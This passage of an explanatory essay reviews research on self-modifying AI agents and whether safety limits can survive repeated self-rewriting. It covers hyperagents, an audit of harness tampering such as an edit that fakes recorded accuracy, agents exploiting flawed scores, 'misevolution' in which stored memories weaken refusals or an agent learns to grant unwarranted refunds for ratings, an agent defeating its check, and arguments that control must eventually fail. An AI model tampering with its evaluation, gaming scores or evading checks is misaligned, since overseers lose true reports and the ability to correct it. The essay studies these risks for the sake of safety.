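The new system improved about as much as the old one on Polyglot. It also learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, raising its accuracy from 0 to 71 per cent. The first agent scored 0 only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so the starting figure exaggerates the gain. A human-designed reviewing agent reached 63 per cent.

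Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the system had become better at improving agents. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze the part that makes modifications, and gave them the new task of grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Starting from agents that scored zero, the frozen part produced graders that matched human experts 63 per cent of the time within 50 rounds. Transferring only this part to the new task gave a gain of 62 points, while transferring only the part that solves tasks gave a gain of 10. The original, unevolved hyperagent made no progress in a typical run.

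This is good evidence that a system can improve the way it improves itself, at least from a simple starting point, but it isn't evidence of accelerating progress. When the evolved hyperagents could keep changing both parts for 200 rounds, they reached 64 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for a fresh start, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

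The evolved agents had also built themselves a memory and a way to track their scores. One stored note records that an earlier change to the reviewing instructions had gone too far, so that the agent accepted 94 per cent of papers and its accuracy fell from 61 to 52 per cent. The agent then rewrote the instructions to reject more papers. It could notice the mistake and try to correct it because its tracked score had fallen. A change that made the agent less safe without affecting the score would not have been detectable in this way.

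In the main experiments, the agents could not change how the outer program evaluated them or chose parents. Zhang and colleagues also withheld the final test tasks from the agents, but they acknowledge that this doesn't stop an agent from gaming the scores it receives during the run.

### An audit of the released runs

The run that removed the markers raises the question of how often such changes go unnoticed. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, searched the published records of several systems for such changes. They count a change as tampering if it breaks an obligation of the harness, such as recording true results, staying within permitted access or including every required test. One example is a two-line edit that sets the recorded accuracy to 100 per cent. The agent need not have intended the result or benefited from it, so a careless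 programming error can count.

They used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the auditor, and first measured its reliability. Another model inserted pairs of edits into real harness changes. Both edits in a pair had the same apparent purpose, but only one broke an obligation. When Luna had to find the bad edits itself, it found 74.9 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 6.3 per cent of the harmless ones. It then examined the real runs:

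| System | What it changes | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings carried by the final best agent, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Designs of other agents | 84.6% | Records too incomplete to trace |
| Hyperagents | Its code, including how it modifies itself | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own code | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | Research files and shared settings, not its own harness | 29.6% | 1.0 |
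| AFlow | The order and combination of steps in a task | 18.3% | 0.3 |

These rates are probably less certain than they look. The 6.3 per cent error rate applies to a single harmless edit, but one round may contain many. If the auditor judged each edit independently, it would wrongly flag at least one edit in about 48 per cent of rounds with ten harmless edits. The true rate of false alarms could be much lower, because ordinary edits may be easier to judge than the inserted harmless ones, which had to resemble tampering. The auditor also missed a quarter of the inserted violations. The audit gives good reason to inspect these systems, but it doesn't establish that the Darwin Gödel Machine tampered with its harness in 63 per cent of rounds.

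The more useful finding is that, in the two systems with the longest runs, the best agent after 80 or 100 rounds still contained some changes that the auditor had flagged in the first ten. Selection by score only works against changes that lower the score. An engineer who reviews only the latest change would miss a fault that entered the code 70 versions ago, so a gate should check the whole new version, not just how it differs from its parent.

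Nearly 60 per cent of the findings for hyperagents concerned evaluation. If the agent could not alter the official evaluation, as the system's designers report, these findings must concern evaluation code inside the agent's own program. Such code can't raise the official score directly, but it can mislead the agent about what to change next.

Self-modification can also make this kind of behaviour less common. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured how often successive versions of a research agent exploited flaws in a score instead of doing the intended work. The tests used 38 combinations of a programming task and a training context, of a kind not used to select the agents. The rate fell from 55 per cent (about 21 cases) in the original to 39 per cent (about 15) in version 47 and 32 per cent (about 12) in version 85. The last drop, between versions 47 and 85, could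 easily be chance. The experiment doesn't identify which rewrites caused the change, so nobody yet knows how to reproduce it.

### When useful changes make an agent less safe

An agent can become less safe without tampering with anything. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to undesirable or harmful results. The paper examines changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it carries out and combines steps).

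The clearest measurements before and after a change come from memory and workflow:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent stored strategies from its earlier work | Harmful requests it refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| The same agent | Attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Agents received records of past successes and failures | Unsafe responses, averaged over the models tested | 0% | 71.8% |
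| AFlow optimised a workflow for programming | Harmful requests it refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| The same workflow | Attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% |

In the first case, an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and summarising what had worked. The model's weights stayed the same, and the only change in the safety test was that the agent's prompt now included these summaries. Adding them weakened the agent's refusals, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the advice in the summaries from the effect of having more text about programming in the prompt.

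The third row has a strong control, because the same models gave no unsafe responses without the memory. But Shao and colleagues wrote the 40 sets of past experiences by hand to test whether a model would follow a shortcut that had earned good ratings. In one case, a medical agent whose past patients had liked reassurance told someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The result shows that misleading experience can lead models to give unsafe responses they would otherwise avoid, but not how often an agent would collect such experience by itself.

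In a simulation of 100 conversations, a customer-service agent behaved steadily until between the 50th and 60th conversations, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to use refunds to earn high ratings, and its safety score collapsed. A gate that tested the agent every 50 conversations would have approved it just before the change.

Changes to a model's weights had a more gradual effect. Shao and colleagues tested models that trained themselves on tasks the models had generated, and all of them became less safe, even when the tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful. When the researchers measured two of these models every ten steps over 200 steps of training, safety tended to fall throughout. A separate agent that operates a computer stopped routinely refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had avoided.

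AFlow produced a harmless-looking workflow that generated three answers and combined them into one. The combining step tended to select the most detailed answer, which for harmful requests was often the most dangerous. For example, it selected a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

The tests on tools provide weaker evidence about self-modification. In 25 pairs of tasks, agents first built a tool for a harmless job and then had a chance to reuse it where security mattered. They acted unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average, sometimes because the tool was faulty and sometimes because they used a sound tool carelessly. The test didn't compare them with agents that wrote new code each time, so it is unclear how much reuse added to the risk. In another test, Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects, and even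 the best agent rejected only 7.3 per cent of the altered versions. This is a serious weakness in agents that adopt outside tools, but the agents tested had it before they changed anything.

Simple warnings helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. A warning to check outside software before adopting it raised the best agent's rejection rate from 7.3 to 69 per cent, but the agent still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects. A protected layer that denied new tools access to passwords and networks would also limit malicious tools that the agent failed to recognise.

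These agents kept changes based on performance and had no gate requiring them to remain safe. The experiments therefore show what can happen without the second condition of the induction, but not that a gate with a suitable safety condition would fail.

### SAHOO and the measurement of drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to add such conditions in *SAHOO*. Their system monitors drift, checks explicit constraints and estimates the risk that a later round will undo earlier gains. They tested it on 63 tasks each in programming, truthful answering and school mathematics, using Qwen3-8B, a small language model. In each of up to 20 rounds per task, the model produces an answer, and the system uses an assessment of that answer to write a prompt asking for a better one. This is a mild form of self-modification, since it mainly changes the prompt.

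The drift measure, called the Goal Drift Index, compares the current answer with the first one:

GDI = 0.38·(change in meaning) + 0.12·(change in vocabulary) + 0.21·(change in layout) + 0.29·(shift in the distribution of answers)

The system estimates the change in meaning between the two answers from the distance between a model's numerical representations of them. The weights and a threshold of 0.44 were chosen to match human judgements of drift on a small set of trial tasks.

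Despite its name, the index measures changes in output, not goals. Suppose the spending program first outputs "The total is €900, so pay this €80 invoice" and later outputs "The total is €900, so do not pay this €80 invoice". The decision is reversed, but the layout and most of the words are the same, so the four changes might be 0.05, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, giving an index of only about 0.06. If the program instead kept its decision but presented it as a long table, the changes might be 0.2, 0.6, 1 and 0.3, giving an index of 0.445, which is enough to stop the process. Correcting a wrong answer also counts as drift. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that a program that had the wrong goal from the start and never changed would score zero.

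The constraints come closer to a specification. They required programs to have valid syntax and avoid forbidden imports, for example, and truthful answers to avoid invented facts and overconfidence. The results were:

| Task | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Average drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Truthful answering | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |
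| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |

The constraints held where a program could check them easily and failed most often where the check required judgement. More than half of the 170 violations were invented facts. The process stopped automatically only if an answer violated all of its constraints. To enforce a limit that must never fail, the system would have to reject any answer with a violation.

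The low average drift is weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because one of the stopping rules ended a task when the index passed its threshold, which helps to keep the average down. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a system without safeguards would probably drift more, but they did not measure this. The paper also gives the share of tasks that settled down before the last round as 27.5 per cent in one place and 91.5 per cent in another, and only the second figure matches the 173 of 189 tasks it reports. The experiment shows that a system can monitor its outputs while it improves them, but not that this monitoring preserves its goals.

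### What carries over to stronger systems

A failure in a weak system is often more informative than a success. Version 114 defeated its check with a model from 2024 and two modifications, without seeing the checking code, so this kind of failure doesn't require exceptional ability, and a stronger system with the same opportunity could presumably do the same. But a weak agent that stays inside its isolated environment may simply have been unable to find a way out. Zhang and colleagues attribute the safety of the Darwin Gödel Machine partly to the limitations of its models, and the later paper on hyperagents warns that such safeguards may become strained or infeasible as systems improve.

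The measured failure rates are harder to apply to more capable systems. Greater ability might reduce some failures, such as adopting software that contains malicious code, and increase others, such as finding flaws in a score. The results so far don't show a simple trend. In the tests with misleading memories, GPT-5 had the lowest rate of unsafe responses and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a leading model at the time, had the highest.

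The experiments also provide little evidence about the strongest methods for bounding a system. None of the systems in the audit had to prove anything before adopting a change, and none had a lifetime error budget. TRUST's experiments did test a statistical gate, but it protected average scores. These studies largely did not test whether a fixed proof checker and a well-protected limiter would hold against a capable system that rewrites itself. The failures do support the theory's advice on where to put the protection, since the marker check failed at an input that the agent controlled.

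Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a self-modifying system must remain correctable, or "teachable", as well as behave well. A system could keep passing every test while it gradually came to give human corrections less weight than success at its task, and people would notice only when they needed to correct it.

Their proposals include testing how strongly a system responds to a batch of corrections. The company could show the spending program 20 examples of a fraud it had missed, then test it on new invoices with the same fraud. Suppose the first version catches 90 per cent of these and the fortieth only 30 per cent, although both handle ordinary invoices equally well. The fortieth may have memorised the examples without learning what they have in common. The company would have a reason to restore an earlier version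 while it still could. It would have to run the test on a separate copy, so that the examples didn't alter the program in use, and repeat it after later modifications.

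## Whether bounds can hold indefinitely

A company can retest the spending program after every modification, but it may also want to know whether the program could stay within its limit forever. Yampolskiy doubts that anyone can guarantee this for a system that keeps rewriting itself. In 2024 he compared the search for such a "perpetual safety device" to the search for a perpetual motion machine. Remmelt Ellen has developed the comparison into a longer argument, much of which he learned from his mentor Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design.

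*Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to Ellen and Landry's theory, applies it to fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems, which run, repair and reproduce their own parts without human help. The theory does not concern programs that people can simply switch off. Nobody has built a fully self-sufficient system. The bound requires that the system never make the Earth uninhabitable for people, so it is far wider than a spending limit.

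### Why Ellen and Landry think control must fail

The argument has four main premises and a conclusion:

1. The system keeps changing. It has to learn from its surroundings to keep going, and it has to replace worn-out parts, which it can't copy perfectly.
2. Only a tiny fraction of the ways it could change are safe for people.
3. Its controls can detect, predict and correct only part of its effects on the world.
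4. Selection favours any change whose effects help the changed parts to last or multiply, whether or not anyone intended it.
5. Therefore, given enough time, the system will reach a state that people can't survive.

Selection works here much as it does in biology. If a program that runs factories exists in many versions, a version whose side effects lead to more chip factories will run on more chips and so become more common, even if no part of the system aims at that. Making chips takes heat and chemicals that would kill people, and Ellen expects the ecosystem to gradually reshape the planet to suit machines. His essay *The Control Problem* compares such a version to Toxoplasma, a parasite that makes infected rats approach cats, which eat them and become its next hosts. The rat is far more capable than the parasite but can't prevent this. Landry estimates that selection among machine parts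 would cause extinction across the ecosystem in less than 500 years. The essay gives reasons to expect this to be fast, such as the speed at which machines copy code, but no calculation.

Ellen argues that selection has a much wider reach than control. A control system has to measure something, predict what will follow, compare the prediction with a goal and act, and it can make errors at each step. Selection needs no measurements, because it acts on any physical effect that helps a part survive. In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a nine-step summary that Ellen helped edit, Will Petillo therefore adds the premise that preserving the system's goals takes more control than any system could have. He argues only that the theory is plausible and does not prove this premise. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, a defender of the theory replied that the reasoning was unfamiliar and took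 long conversations to convey.

Without that proof, the other premises don't establish the conclusion. The small number of safe changes means little by itself, because the share of possible paths that are safe is not the probability that a program will follow one. If only one in 1,000 possible rewrites is safe at each step, only one path in 10³⁰ is safe for ten steps, and a program that chose rewrites at random would almost certainly leave it. But a program with an acceptance gate that accepts only the safe rewrite at each step will stay on that path.

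Partial control may also be enough. A thermostat can keep a room at 20°C without tracking every molecule of air. Partial control is a more serious problem for a bound such as human survival, which depends on more variables than anyone can list.

Selection doesn't always make harmful variants spread. Suppose a harmful variant multiplies 1 per cent faster per generation than the version the designers want. If it starts as one copy in a million, it will make up half the population after about 1,400 generations. But if a check removes 2 per cent of its copies in each generation, its numbers relative to the normal version shrink by about 1 per cent per generation (1.01 × 0.98 ≈ 0.99), and it dies out. Defenders of the theory can reply that a check removes only the variants it recognises, so selection will favour those it misses. Petillo's comparison with cancer allows for both outcomes, since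 the immune system suppresses most cancerous cells but not all, and he leaves open whether an AI would do better.

### The comparison with perpetual motion

A perpetual motion machine, which would do work forever without outside energy, is impossible because energy is conserved and the machine loses some to its surroundings. Ellen's "perpetual learning machine" would instead lose its intended behaviour through contact with the world. He presents it as an idealisation, like the perfectly efficient engine in physics textbooks, and accepts that no real machine will run forever.

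The comparison illustrates the claim but doesn't support it. No known law of physics makes good behaviour leak away as energy does. A self-modifying system can also use outside energy to compare several copies of a rule and restore any that are damaged. Computers already preserve files this way for longer than any single disk lasts. The argument therefore still needs a proof that the necessary control is impossible.

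Mitchell Porter made a similar objection in comments on Ellen's essay. He accepted that selection would push machines towards taking over the Earth, but not that this pressure must prevail. He thought some minds in some worlds could manage their own evolution and others couldn't. In his view, one could easily describe toy worlds where a self-modifying system keeps its guarantees. An example is the program described earlier that replaces its method of choosing invoices every night while fixed code enforces the limit. A proof of impossibility would have to identify something about the real world that defeats every possible system.

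Ellen answered that the real world has too many effects to control, and that the controllable share shrinks as a system gains components. Porter offered the protection of cows in India as an example of lasting restraint. Ellen replied that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old and that cows and people need nearly the same environment. Ellen added that restraint among machines would have to be almost universal, because a small group without it could kill everyone. This is a strong objection to relying on voluntary restraint, but a weaker one if most of the machines can stop the rest. Porter concluded that Ellen's points could at best show that the problem is unsolvable in practice, not that a solution is logically impossible. Ellen considers practical unsolvability reason enough to restrict AI development.

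### When enough time means certain failure

Let pₖ be the chance that modification k breaks the bound, given that all earlier ones kept it. The chance of getting through n modifications is then

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

If every pₖ is at least some fixed p > 0, this product is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows, so the system will eventually fail with probability 1, however small p is. Bukatin (2024), in *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, makes this point and concludes that the risk per step must fall quickly enough as a system improves itself.

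Risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on for successive modifications fall quickly enough that the system may never fail. The chance of no failure is 3/4 after one modification, 3/4 × 8/9 = 2/3 after two, and 2/3 × 15/16 = 5/8 after three. After n modifications it is (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which falls toward 1/2 as n grows. The system therefore has an even chance of never failing, although it keeps modifying itself forever and every modification carries some risk.

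| Risk of each modification | No failure in 10 | No failure in 1,000 | No failure ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1/100 | 90% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | 55% | 50.05% | 50% |
| 1/1,000², 1/1,001², 1/1,002², … | 99.999% | 99.95% | 99.9% |

The second row shows that failure can be certain even when the risks shrink towards zero. As long as no single modification is sure to fail, the system has some chance of lasting forever if and only if its risks add up to a finite total. The lifetime error budgets described earlier rely on the same condition.

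A good record can't establish that the total is finite. Suppose engineers know only that the risk is constant, and consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n modifications without a failure, they should put the chance of failure at the next one at 1/(n + 2), a result due to Pierre-Simon Laplace. This estimate keeps falling, but only as slowly as the risks in the second row. After 1,000 successful modifications, the engineers should still give the next 1,000 only about a 50 per cent chance of all succeeding. To be more confident, they need a reason to believe that the risk is very low or falling.

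### What could make real risks shrink

A small number of independent checks could greatly reduce the risk. If each check misses one bad change in ten, c independent checks together miss one in 10ᶜ. Even if every proposed change is bad, keeping the risk of modification k at or below 1/k² requires only six checks at the thousandth modification and 12 at the millionth.

Redundancy can also protect the rules themselves. Suppose a system stores three copies of its safety rules and restores them every hour by majority vote. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of damage in any hour, the vote can fail only when at least two are damaged in the same hour, which happens about once in 38 years on average. With five copies the average wait is about 11,000 years, and with seven it is about 3 million. Any fixed number of copies still leaves a constant risk, so failure is certain eventually,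 though perhaps long after anyone needs the system.

A critic commenting on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argued that backups can cancel small errors before they compound, and that a more intelligent system should be better at maintaining them. A defender of the theory replied that error correction works well for stored bits, and backups for aircraft, where the software isn't constantly changing. A self-modifying system keeps gaining parts that can interact in new ways. The reply identifies a real limit, because a majority vote among copies can restore a known rule but can't determine whether a new rule is safe. Redundancy is therefore most useful for protecting the fixed parts of a system, such as its checker.

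Checks can also fail together. Another defender of the theory mentioned the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight even though both the manufacturer and the regulator had procedures to prevent it. One distracted worker might leave out the bolts on the same day that another skips the inspection. The formula above still holds when failures are connected, because each pₖ depends on what happened before, but engineers can no longer calculate pₖ by multiplying the error rates of separate checks. If one bad change in 10,000 falls into a blind spot that all 12 checks share, adding more checks of the same kind won't catch it. Self-modification makes shared blind spots more likely, because a system may install the same faulty update in all its checks at once.

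Lasting success can also be more likely than the risk per modification suggests if failures share a common cause. Suppose a checker has a 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that lets every modification break the bound, and is otherwise perfect. Before the system starts, each planned modification has a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe, but the system has a 99 per cent chance of never failing, because the safety of every modification depends on whether the checker has that one flaw. A constant risk makes eventual failure certain only if the risk stays at that level after a long run of successes. This is another advantage of a fixed proof checker, which engineers mainly have to get right once.

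### Fewer changes, or smaller ones

Designers could also limit the number or rate of modifications. A system that modifies itself once in each of years 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on will make ten modifications in its first 1,000 years and 20 in its first million. If each modification has a one in 1,000 risk of failure, the chance that at least one fails is about 1 per cent after 1,000 years and 2 per cent after a million. This calculation omits hardware faults and changes in the outside world between modifications. Ellen would object that a self-sufficient system can't slow down this much because it has to keep adapting and replacing parts. The method is better suited to systems that people maintain.

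Bukatin conjectures that invariants are easier to maintain when change is gradual. A new version only slightly different from the current one is unlikely to gain an overwhelming advantage over it, and engineers can more easily predict the effects of the change. He suggests initially running new code slowly, installing it in only a few copies of the system, or weakening its outputs, then lifting these restrictions as confidence grows. Some older copies could keep running unchanged, which would also help if a faulty update disabled the newer ones.

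Dividing a large change into small steps reduces the total risk only if the risk of each step falls faster than its size. Suppose one large change has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the bound, and engineers divide it into 100 equal steps. If risk is proportional to the size of a change, each step has a risk of 0.01 per cent and the total is still about 1 per cent. If risk is proportional to the square of the size, the total falls to about 0.01 per cent. But if every installation also has a 0.05 per cent chance of going wrong, the 100 installations add about 5 per cent to the total.

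Gradual change has a clearer advantage when people can find and undo mistakes between steps. If a company tries a new spending rule in one of its 100 branches first, a bad rule costs much less than it would in all of them. But a single overspending branch still violates a limit that must never be exceeded.

Bukatin doesn't claim that gradual change provides a guarantee. He expects many invariants to hold only approximately, and wants the system to help discover and refine them. He also doubts that values imposed from outside would survive many drastic rebuilds, and would rather look for invariants that superintelligent AIs have their own reasons to keep, such as avoiding technologies that could destroy them along with everything else. He acknowledges that such invariants would not be enough to protect people. For example, a permanent twofold change in oxygen concentration would be catastrophic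 for humans but not a serious problem for AI systems.

### Guarantees for a stated period

In practice, Ellen is concerned with decades to centuries, and Petillo says that the arguments he summarises don't assume infinite time. So a proof that failure is eventually certain would not be enough for their purpose. A system with a constant failure risk of one in a billion per year is certain to fail eventually, but its chance of failing within a century is about one in ten million. To show that control will fail within centuries, Ellen and Landry need evidence that the yearly risk is high.

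Ellen's essay also makes a weaker claim, that nobody can ever establish a sound upper limit on the chance that such a system will cause human extinction. This doesn't mean extinction will happen. The claim is easier to accept for machines that reshape the whole planet, because a good track record can't provide such a limit and nobody has the model of the world that a proof would need. Ellen argues that this uncertainty alone would be enough reason not to build the system.

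For systems that people can stop, a guarantee for a stated period or number of modifications requires much less, because the risk per modification can stay constant if it is low enough, as with the daily risk of model error discussed earlier. The guarantee should specify both a period and a number, because hardware faults and changes in suppliers' behaviour depend more on elapsed time than on the number of rewrites. A program that rewrites itself every night takes nearly three years to make 1,000 changes, while one that rewrites itself every second takes about 17 minutes.

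The company could renew the guarantee whenever it expires, but the risks of successive periods accumulate. Still, each renewal lets people examine the current version, update their model of the world and decide whether to continue.

That decision is worth little if they can no longer stop the system. A program might stay within its spending limit throughout the period while copying itself to computers the company doesn't control. So the guarantee should also require that people can still switch off and replace the system when the period ends. This requirement would probably be hardest to meet for a self-sufficient machine ecosystem, which could keep running without human help.
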